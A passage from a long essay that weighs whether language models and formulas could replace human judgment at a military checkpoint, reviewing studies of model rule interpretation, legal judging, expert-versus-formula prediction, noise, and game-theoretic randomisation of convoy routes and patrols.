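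The third and fourth experiments tested time pressure, and their results are harder to interpret. In an earlier study, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, while people who had to wait fifteen seconds gave more weight to its text, perhaps because the pause let them suppress a first moral reaction. Nunes and colleagues gave models the same instructions. The instructions could not change how long a model computed, because it replied with a single token either way. A model that had merely learned the published results should therefore show the same shift as people, while one that had mastered the concept of a rule should ignore the instruction.

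GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instruction to hurry or reflect. Gemini Pro counted cases like the guide dog's as violations 54 percent of the time when told to hurry and 70 percent when told to reflect, which is the human pattern. Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern more weakly, but on cases like the monkey's it moved in the opposite direction from people. All four of the newer, smaller models reacted to the instruction, two as people do and two differently, but these reactions appeared only with some wordings of the prompt. The researchers see the results overall as evidence against memorisation. A sceptic could answer that six of the eight models responded to a sentence that should have made no difference, which by the researchers' own standard counts against competence.

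The last experiment added five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bringing the total to thirteen. It varied how much reasoning each model could write out before answering. The amount of reasoning had no detectable effect on three of them. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS, leaned further towards purpose when they reasoned for longer, whereas a pause makes people lean towards the text.

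### What speakers leave unsaid

People often have to infer a purpose or condition that nobody has stated, and the evidence is less favourable to models on this task. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested it with sentences containing "if" in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. In elementary logic, "if p, then q" implies nothing about q when p is false, but in conversation people infer more. From "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", they usually infer that he gets nothing if he doesn't mow it. From "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they may infer that the pizza is there whether he is hungry or not.

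The researchers gave 313 people and 25 models sentences of both types in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, and told them that the first half was false, so Paul had not mowed the lawn and John was not hungry. People made the inference about the money in more than 88 percent of cases and the one about the pizza in 57 percent. Most models read both types the same way. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed elementary logic, under which neither sentence settles the question. Eight others read every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97 percent of the questions like Paul's and 17 percent of those like John's.

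The same gap could matter for a standing order. Any soldier ordered to fire if a vehicle runs the barrier would understand not to fire at vehicles that stop. A machine that kept to elementary logic would not infer this, because the order's wording covers only vehicles that don't stop.

Still, some of the answers that Morosi and colleagues scored as wrong are easy to defend. They asked whether Paul got the money "based on what Mary says", and a careful person could reply that Mary's words do not settle it. People also missed the inference about the pizza in more than two in five of their answers. The experiment shows that the models of late 2025 interpreted these sentences differently from most people, but it does not show that they interpreted them badly.

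### Mistakes that people and models share

Critics often say that language models only match patterns, whereas people reason from an inner model of how the world works. Experimenters usually test only the claim about machines, but Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested both claims. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a missing word and two options to fill it. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so it should get colder.

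People chose the right option only 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Irrelevant details had large effects. When coffee replaced the soup on the table, 79 percent of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but when stew replaced the soup, fewer than 1 percent did. People tended to repeat their mistakes when the researchers asked them the same questions later, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors. The models had trouble with the same kinds of question. For one small open model, Google's gemma-4-12b, the correlation with human accuracy across question categories was 0.89.

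Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced this likeness. They examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text into the processing of later ones.

1. They made small changes to each scenario. Some changes altered the correct answer, as when a painting to the north of Ali became a painting to the south. Others altered only the content, as when the painting became a mountain.
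2. They estimated how much the model's output would change if a single head behaved as it did for the altered scenario while the rest of the model processed the original. This let them rank the heads by whether they responded more to abstract relations or to particular content.
3. They switched off more and more heads of each type and compared the model's answers with people's again.

Model answers quickly became less like human answers when researchers switched off the attention heads that responded to content. Switching off the heads that responded to abstract relations had a smaller effect than switching off heads at random. The difference between content heads and abstract heads also appeared in the combined results from fifteen models.

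These findings weaken the common argument that a model is only matching patterns, not reasoning, if its answer changes when stew replaces coffee. People's answers change in the same way, and few critics would conclude that people don't reason. Either pattern-matching is a large part of ordinary reasoning, as Studdiford and Lupyan believe, or sensitivity to irrelevant content is a poor test of whether someone or something reasons.

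The experiments do not show whether people and models work the same way inside, because the researchers switched off parts of the models only. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy, so some of the lost resemblance to people may simply be general damage. The most accurate models resembled people least. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, partly by avoiding mistakes that people make, but the researchers could not look inside them to see how. They also point out that people can step back from a wrong answer and recognise the error.

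Some of the human answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. Somebody who hears about a stew and a stove may assume that the speaker is describing how Ali heats the stew, since there would be little reason to mention the stove otherwise. Morosi and colleagues treat this habit of going beyond the literal words as the human skill that models lack, but in the stew question people are marked wrong for it.

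### The dispute over "real" reasoning

The case against models rests largely on their instability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys several hundred studies, most from 2023 to 2025. Researchers found, for example, that models trained on a statement like "A is B" often could not answer a question that required "B is A". Models also changed their answers when the options in a multiple-choice question were reordered, and contradicted their own moral judgments when a question was slightly reworded. This last failure bears directly on the use of a machine at a checkpoint, because the reports it receives will vary in wording.

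The survey by Song and colleagues is more useful as a list of changes that a tester should try before trusting a good score than as an estimate of how often models fail, because they looked for failures. Many of the models have also been out of use for some time. Song and colleagues describe several weaknesses as fundamental, meaning that they come from how language models are built, but tests of particular models can support that claim only until a model built the same way does better.

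The best-known tests in the dispute come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the procedure. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning instead of more. Many readers took this as proof that the models had not really been reasoning.

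Alex Lawsen replied that the researchers had made the models list every move, which for tall stacks took more text than the models could produce, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A model could handle a tall stack when asked to write a program that printed the moves. Lawsen had written his reply partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author, and it contained errors. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results partly supported each side. The models did very well on solvable river crossings, even large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time.

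The Tower of Hanoi episode matters less to the question of judgment than the attention it received suggests. The puzzle can be solved entirely by following rules, and a player who knows the procedure fails only by losing their place. Turing's clerk with the book of rules could do it. A machine might lose its place after two hundred moves and still recognise a runaway ambulance, and being able to print 32,767 correct moves would not help it do so.

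Tests with unfamiliar tasks come closer. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems learn new things, released ARC-AGI-3. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported a best score of about 0.5 percent among models available at release, then 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

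The September figure depends on the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. On the same day it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats the lower score as the one for comparing models. The higher score is also informative, because anybody who put a model in charge of a gate would install a whole system, including a harness. Either score makes it hard to maintain that language models can handle only what they have seen before. But the test environments are easy to score because their designers fixed the rules and chose the goal, while nobody has defined in advance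 what counts as winning at the checkpoint.

### Standards and the spread of answers

Law contains many questions with no such fixed answer. A duty to take reasonable care, for example, is a standard rather than a rule like a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, so somebody has to judge what it requires in each case. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how long a police traffic stop should last and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal.

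The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but their spread differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 25 questions and was usually narrower. On the landlord question, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while a typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. There were exceptions, such as the detention of immigrants, where the models varied more than people. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule.

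Nunes and colleagues had also found little variation in the models' ratings, despite trying to prevent this. Before their first experiment, they tested ten temperature settings for each model and chose the one whose variation was closest to people's. The standard deviation of the ratings was still only 0.57 to 0.70 points for the models, compared with 1.16 for people, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Some models gave a story exactly the same rating every time.

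These figures measure different things. The human figure measures disagreement among 115 people, while each model's figure measures variation across 240 runs of one model. If one person could rate the same story 240 times without remembering her earlier answers, her ratings might not vary much either. This is a weaker explanation for the models' agreement on the reasonableness questions, where the researchers pooled models from six companies. Twelve of those models would not make a jury in the usual sense, since they would agree for reasons that have little to do with the case, such as similar training text. How much would be lost by replacing human jurors with models depends on how much of the disagreement among human jurors is noise.

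The models' answers also leaned in particular directions. Their median for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days, against 10 for people, and they allowed twice as many weeks before a criminal trial and twice as many months for a ban on working for a competitor. Patel and colleagues suspect a tilt towards governments and companies, though they call this finding preliminary. (They also found that the models agreed slightly more with men, white people, older people and graduates than with others.)

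Part of the tilt may have arisen simply because the models recalled a legal rule when the question called for a judgment. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing somebody after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The researchers had also told the models to reply with a number and no reasoning, which may have encouraged recall. Recall cannot explain every difference, however. The models' median answer was that a car manufacturer should spend 5 percent of its profits on extra safety features, while people said 15 percent, and no familiar law sets such a figure.

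### Writing a judgment

A judge has to give reasons as well as an answer. In 2025 Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, let three models attempt the exam for new members. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. GPT-4.1 answered 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. For the written part, each model had to decide a case and justify its decision, with access to statutes and earlier rulings that the human candidates did not have. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and the official examining committee gave 37 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to the Polish model Bielik.

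All three models received zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to the wrong points, and GPT-4.1 resolved a problem that was not in the case. Yet in a separate test on about a hundred past cases, GPT-4.1 was almost perfect at checking formal points such as dates, fees and whether the appellant had notified the other side. It did best when the task could nearly be reduced to rules and worst when it had to decide which provision mattered, which is the same difficulty Kant's physician had.

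Each model made only one attempt at one case, without special training in Polish law. The search software sometimes supplied passages from the wrong statute because the vocabulary was similar, so the failures were not entirely due to the models. Newer models might well pass. The marking results will probably stay relevant for longer. GPT-4o marked the three papers using the criteria and the correct legal analysis, and awarded them 88, 90 and 85. It gave each paper 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions, where the committee had given none. The committee members had also found the judgments convincing at first because the language was so professional, and they changed their minds only after reading closely.

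### Matching people and judging well

The Polish examiners marked the models against the law, while most of the other experiments compared them with ordinary people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Judge AI* (2025), for example, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges' decisions varied with sympathy and showed no clear effect of precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and prompts urging it to decide more like human judges made no difference.

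In a sequel, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. The model reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges often did not. It applied the law better than the judges but, as in the earlier test, did not decide the way they did.

Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, and in these two cases it followed rules more strictly than the judges did. But Nunes and colleagues found that models give considerable weight to a rule's purpose, which suggests that they can look past its wording. A defendant's likeable manner is not part of any law's purpose, and most people would want a judge to ignore it. Sympathy can, however, be the first sign that a general rule fits a case badly, and Aristotle's fair judge would then look again at what the legislator had intended. An experiment whose designers decided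 beforehand that sympathy is irrelevant cannot show whether the model would notice such a case.

A machine that replaced the guard would raise the same difficulty. Engineers could train a model on thousands of decisions by experienced soldiers until it matched them almost perfectly, but it would then also fire at the vehicles they wrongly fire at. To test its judgment, someone has to decide which vehicles it should have let through, and experienced officers will disagree about the hard cases.

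## When chance harms a decision and when it helps

Officers may disagree about whether the guard should have fired because they noticed different things about the vehicle. They may also disagree for reasons unrelated to it, such as a bad night's sleep or a report of a bombing that one of them has just read. This second kind of disagreement is noise, and a machine that learned from the officers' verdicts would do better without it. But an attacker can exploit a guard who always does the same thing, so some variation may be worth keeping or even adding.

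### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. An expert can study the facts about the person and form an opinion, or a clerk can put some of the facts into a formula. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that had tried both, depending on how strictly he chose them. According to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. Meehl was cautious because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he knew too little about the experts' skill.

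One of the studies compared how well a clerk and counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. The clerk used an equation based on each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had those two numbers as well as several other tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. The extra information did not make them more accurate than the clerk. For men, the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades, and the counsellors' had 0.35. For women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69.

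*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises a much larger review, of 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct. The experts usually had more information than the formula and never had less. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field in which experts should trust their own opinion. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 percent.

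These results concern only part of judgment. In most of these studies, people had already decided which features of a case matter when they chose what went into the formula, so only the weight of each feature remained to be decided. In one of Meehl's examples, skilled readers of case files could identify useful information but could not combine it into a prediction. They rated several fairly complex features of each client from an initial interview, and a crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the progress of a new group of clients. When the same readers predicted each client's progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

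Meehl also described when an expert ought to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. The runaway ambulance is the same kind of exception to the standing order. But people see such exceptions too often. In another study from Meehl's book, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. A commander who lets guards depart from a rule therefore needs to check how often their departures are right.

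### What inconsistency costs

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit of an insurance company. Underwriters, who set premiums, priced the same realistic cases without consulting each other. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent of their average price. The median difference was 55 percent, the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43 percent.

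The harm that noise does follows from a standard equation in statistics:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a claim will cost 100 (in thousands of dollars), and an adjuster says 90 on half her days and 130 on the others. Her average is 110, so her bias is 10, and her estimates fall 20 on either side of that average. Her average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If she said 110 every day, she would still be 10 too high, but her average squared error would drop to 100. Removing the variation helps only because it is unrelated to what the claim will cost. If she said 130 mainly when a claim was going to be expensive, the variation would reflect skill, and removing it would make her less accurate.

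In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg tested how much experts lose in this way. He explained that boredom, fatigue and illness may lead a clinician to judge identical cases differently. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, 861 in all, by their scores on the eleven scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, then used this model to rate the patients again. He didn't use the patients' true diagnoses to calculate the weights, so the model contained no information that the psychologist lacked.

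Yet 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The typical gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis to one of 0.31, but it held up on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model still won 72 percent of the comparisons. He gave an equation for the gain:

gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

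R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum of scores predicts the diagnosis, and it averaged 0.46. R_s measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and it averaged 0.77. G, the correlation between those two weighted sums, averaged 0.68. C, the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, averaged 0.08 and measures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. The model therefore gains about 0.072 in accuracy by dropping everything in the ratings that does not fit a weighted sum, and loses about 0.046 because some of what it drops was right. The psychologists did have some insight that the models lacked, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that insight raised it.

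Not everything the models dropped was necessarily random, since a psychologist might also have consistently applied a complicated but useless theory. In a stricter test in 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the models' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. On Goldberg's patients, these random formulas averaged 0.30, nearly as good as the psychologists' models. Most of the models' small advantage over the psychologists came from treating every patient the same way.

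Consistency helped much less than knowing how past cases turned out. A simple formula that researchers had derived from patients' actual diagnoses scored 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also helped more than modelling each one separately, raising the typical score from 0.28 to 0.35. A model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging works when people's errors are independent enough to cancel out. Asking one language model the same question 29 times would help less, because its answers share whatever mistakes it learned in training.

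Setting a language model's temperature to 0 doesn't remove all its noise either, because its answer may still depend on how a patrol happens to word its report. To measure that noise, an engineer would have to give the model many differently worded descriptions of each vehicle, as the insurance company gave each case to many underwriters.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts have reliable intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sized up a burning building at a glance and thought of one good plan, without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had come to distrust intuition, partly because of Meehl's work. He and Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if her surroundings contain regular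 connections between cues she can notice and what happens next, and if she has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse may be right that a premature baby is falling ill before the blood test shows it. Someone who picks shares for a living may feel just as certain, even though share prices don't offer cues regular enough to learn from, so confidence doesn't show whether an intuition can be trusted.

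In *Meat versus Machines*, Steve Gerras and Andrew Hill of the US Army War College argue that war seldom satisfies these conditions, because circumstances change, feedback comes late or not at all, and officers who decide badly may not live to learn from it. They conclude that armed forces should stop assuming that a commander's intuition will always be better than a machine's. Kahneman and Klein were less pessimistic. They compared war to poker, in which good play reliably improves the odds even though a good player often loses a hand, and held that people can learn skills in such conditions.

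Gerras and Hill are right that a machine can survive its mistakes more easily, and one machine's lessons can also be passed to thousands of others. But a machine can't learn from a mistake unless someone discovers it. If smoke and confusion prevent a commander from finding out whether a strike hit the right house, that fact will also be missing from the records a machine would learn from. The conditions for learning can vary even within one job, such as the guard's. He sees hundreds of harmless drivers a day, so he probably knows how tired or nervous drivers behave, but he may never have seen an attacker. If so, his feeling that a driver looks like an attacker isn't based on experience, and a machine that had watched the same road would have no better basis for judging.

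### Two routes for a convoy

Replacing many guards with copies of one machine would also help attackers, because it would remove the differences between guards. A trick that worked at one gate would work at all the others. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does, shows how a commander can deal with an opponent who learns his habits.

Suppose a supply convoy can take either of two routes each day, and an enemy with a single ambush party waits on one of them. An ambush on route A, in a narrow valley, costs the convoy 4 trucks. On route B, which is more open, it costs 1. If the enemy waits on the other route, the convoy loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the convoy takes A. Its expected loss is 4p if the enemy waits on A and 1 − p if he waits on B. As p rises the first figure grows and the second shrinks, so the worse of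 the two is smallest where they are equal:

4p = 1 − p, so p = 1/5, and the expected loss is 0.8.

| Convoy's plan | Expected loss if the enemy waits on A | Expected loss if the enemy waits on B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A one time in five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A commander who always chose the safer route would lose 100 trucks in 100 days once the enemy noticed. By drawing lots with the right probabilities, he can expect to lose 80, wherever the enemy waits. He could publish the probabilities as long as he kept each day's draw secret. If the enemy also draws lots, and waits on route A one day in five on average, the commander can't reduce his expected loss below 80. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own plan, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

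Being unpredictable is not enough, as the third row shows. A commander who tossed a fair coin would be harder to predict than one who always took B, but could lose twice as many trucks. The right plan also takes some discipline. One day in five, the commander draws the valley, where he would lose the most trucks in an ambush, and he will be tempted to draw again. If he always does, he will end up taking B every day.

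In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a larger version of this calculation. ARMOR, a program by Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California, scheduled their vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and their dog patrols in its terminals. The program assumes that an attacker will watch how often the police cover each place and then choose the target that suits him best. It sets the probability of covering each place to get the best result for the police against such an attacker. More valuable places get more patrols, but an attacker can't count on any place being unguarded. It is hard to tell how well this works, because attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one proves very little. The schedule is also only as good as the police's estimates of how much harm an attack on each place would do.

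A well-known objection to all such plans comes from Bayesian decision theory, which holds that people should put probabilities on whatever they are unsure of and choose the option with the best expected result. If the commander thinks the enemy will wait on A with probability q, his expected loss is 4q on A and 1 − q on B. A is better if q is below 1/5, and B is better if it is above. Drawing lots gives him a weighted average of the two expected losses, which can never be lower than the smaller one. So he should take the route with the smaller expected loss, and drawing lots is harmless only when the two are equal.

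The philosopher Thomas Icard accepts this argument but thinks that it assumes too much about the person deciding. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, takes the example of a footballer about to take a penalty. If he kicked right the last three times, the goalkeeper may expect right again, or may expect him to think of that and kick left. The kicker has no time to turn these guesses into a probability that he could defend, and choosing a side at random at least stops the goalkeeper from outwitting him. Icard's advice is to randomise when there is no more time to think and the best-looking option involves chance. He sets aside opponents who find out the probabilities before they act, because nobody disputes that chance helps against them. A convoy that uses the same roads for months will often face exactly that sort of opponent. (Nuclear strategists have also proposed threats that rely on chance,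 but those are meant to frighten an opponent, and the convoy's lots only keep him guessing.)

### Chance in place of memory

Icard's other reason for randomising applies even without an opponent. Its best-known illustration is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

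He can't plan to leave at the second exit, because he will not know which one it is. If he plans to leave whenever he sees an exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he plans always to drive on, he gets 1. But suppose that at each exit he drives on with probability p. He reaches home if he passes the first exit and leaves at the second, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected result is:

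4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so randomizing gives him a third more than the best fixed plan. But he has to toss a fresh coin at each exit. A single toss in the bar would only choose between the two fixed plans, which yield 0 and 1, so its average could not exceed 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in a puzzle about what the driver should think on the road. Suppose he decided in the bar always to drive on. When he comes to an exit, it is as likely to be the second as the first, so leaving now seems worth half of 4, or 2, which is better than the motel. He has learned nothing unexpected, yet he wants to change his plan. If he acts on this reasoning, he will leave at the first exit and get 0. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he can control only what he does at the exit in front of him, and must take what he does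 at the other one as given. The puzzle then disappears under the plan with p = 2/3. The exit in front of him is the first with probability 3/5, and leaving and driving on are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to change the plan.

Every machine has a limited memory, and chance can help make up for it. Icard describes a device that watches repeated tosses of a coin and must guess whether the coin lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time. The two are equally likely at the start, and the device can remember only its current guess. The best rule without chance is to guess 99 until the first tail and 90 from then on. After 100 tosses the device is right 68 percent of the time, but after 500 it does hardly better than a random guess, because even the 99-percent coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. The device does better if, after a tail, each head gives it about a 3 percent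 chance of switching back to 99. It is then right about 77 percent of the time, however long the tosses continue.

A little more memory would help the driver more than any amount of chance. If he could tie a knot in his handkerchief at the first exit, he would get 4 every time. Engineers can usually add memory to a machine, so this reason for randomising matters most where machines can't store or share the information they need. For example, two identical machines that have lost radio contact might have to cover two gates. If they have the same program and the same information, and nothing distinguishes them, they will both go to the same gate. If each tosses a coin, they will cover both gates half the time. This is the driver's problem again, but with two machines deciding in different places instead of one driver deciding at different times.

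### Chance in learning

Turing thought it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine". He compared learning to a search, such as looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One could start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random. Random search may try the same number twice, but it doesn't require keeping track of past attempts, and it can't get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. In this example the orderly method is faster. It reaches the only answer, 81, on its 31st attempt, while random guessing takes 149 attempts on average. But Turing expected a learner to have very many satisfactory ways of behaving, in which case trying one twice hardly matters. He added that evolution also searches at random, since there is no way to keep track of the combinations of genes already tried.

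A learner that acts while it learns has a further reason to vary its actions, because if it always repeats a decent choice, it will never discover a better one. Suppose a program chooses between two dishes at a restaurant. The first time it tried them, dish A was a 6 out of 10 and dish B was a 3, although B averages 8. If the program always orders the dish with the best record, it will keep ordering A as long as A's average stays above 3. If it picks a dish at random one time in ten, it will order B about once in every twenty visits and eventually learn that B is better. Icard notes that a Bayesian could in principle calculate the ideal order in which to try the dishes without using chance, but for problems of realistic size the calculation is too large to carry out.

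Developers rely on the same principle when they train language models by scoring their outputs. The model has to produce different answers to the same problem so that training can favor the better ones. This doesn't justify experimenting once a machine is in use, because an armed machine that explored at a checkpoint would sometimes fire, or hold its fire, only as a test. Its developers can let it explore in a simulator and turn exploration off before giving it a weapon.

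### How well people, animals and models randomise

People who try to write down a random series of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have about a 77 percent chance of including a run of four or more, but many people would leave such a run out because it does not look random. An opponent can profit from this habit by betting on a switch after two or three repeats.

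People get better at acting randomly when something depends on it. Icard describes an experiment in which Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu had people play a game against each other for money, without asking them to be random. The players' choices passed fairly strict statistical tests for randomness. Professional athletes have also come close. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied important tennis matches and found that servers won the point about as often when they served to the left as when they served to the right, as game theory predicts for players who mix their serves correctly. But they switched sides too often for their serves to be truly random.

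Animals can also behave as if at random. In an experiment by Armando Machado, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got food more often if they used all short sequences of pecks equally. When only single pecks counted, the birds learned to alternate. When pairs counted, they learned to peck twice left, then twice right. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right, repeated. No pigeon found it, but almost all of them began to peck in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from chance. This fits Icard's account well, since the birds used a fixed pattern until it became too long to remember, then switched to something like chance.

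Prey animals use unpredictability against predators. Many moths fly straight away from a distant bat, but loop and dive erratically when they hear one close by. Paolo Domenici and colleagues found in 2008 that cockroaches flee from a puff of air in one of several preferred directions, at roughly 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the threat, and that an observer can't easily predict which. This looks much like the commander's plan, because the cockroach picks unpredictably from a short list of good options. The ability evolved in animals that needed to survive, but using it takes no reflection or human feelings.

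Language models learn from human text, and some randomise as badly as people do. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked models for series of coin tosses. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias the researchers tested for, often more strongly than people, while the older GPT-3.5 was closer to chance. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more random. All three models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models randomise.

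Setting the temperature can't reliably fix this, because the probabilities also depend on the scores the model gives each option. At a temperature of 1, the model would send the convoy down route A one time in five only if it scored B higher than A by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Even then, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce A's share to one in 17 and raise the convoy's worst-case loss from 0.8 to 0.94. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase A's share to one in three and the loss to 1.33, which is worse than always taking B.

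It is much simpler to generate the randomness with ordinary code than to ask the model for it. Once somebody has worked out the probabilities, a single line of code can draw a number from 1 to 5 and send the convoy down route A if it is a 1. However, the enemy must not be able to predict the draw. Turing pointed out that a machine could appear to have a random element if its choices depended on the digits of π. If the convoy's routes were chosen this way, an enemy who found out could look up every route in advance. Engineers avoid the problem by using secret starting values or physical sources of chance, such as electrical noise in a circuit.

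### Which human randomness to copy

There is little reason to copy a person's inconsistency from one day to the next. Moods don't make guards unpredictable, because moods have patterns. If guards grow careless before dawn, attackers will come then. Even if a guard's moods followed no pattern, there would be no reason to expect his choices to vary in the right proportions. The wrong proportions can be worse than not varying at all, as when the commander with the fair coin lost more trucks than the one who never varied.

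Disagreement between people is more valuable, though not because it is random. One officer may have noticed the ambulance's smoking brakes and another the missing number plate, and a machine trained only on their average verdict would lose both observations. They may also disagree because one puts more weight on the lives in the ambulance and the other on the lives in the camp. Averaging their verdicts would then be a compromise on a moral question that somebody with authority ought to decide openly, rather than a way to remove an error.

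Deliberate randomness is worth copying, both against opponents who learn and in training, and a machine needs nothing human to do it. It can draw lots more reliably than a commander, and it won't be tempted to draw again when the lot falls on A. But someone must first do the harder work of deciding that an ambush in the valley is four times as bad as one on the open road. If it were nine times as bad, the convoy should take A only one time in ten. That ratio depends on how much the commander values his drivers' lives, and a random-number generator can't make that judgment.

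He also has to decide which choices to leave to chance. Icard cites experiments in which people were reluctant to let a coin decide between equally good options when the stakes were high and moral. That reluctance can be a mistake, since drawing lots is often the fairest way to decide who takes the most dangerous watch. At the barrier, the reluctance is partly right. Searching one ambulance in five, chosen by lot, delays an innocent crew by a few minutes and makes using a stolen ambulance risky for an attacker. Firing on one runaway ambulance in five would be just as unpredictable, but it would kill people on the basis of a random draw.

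## What survival and reproductive drives do in human decisions

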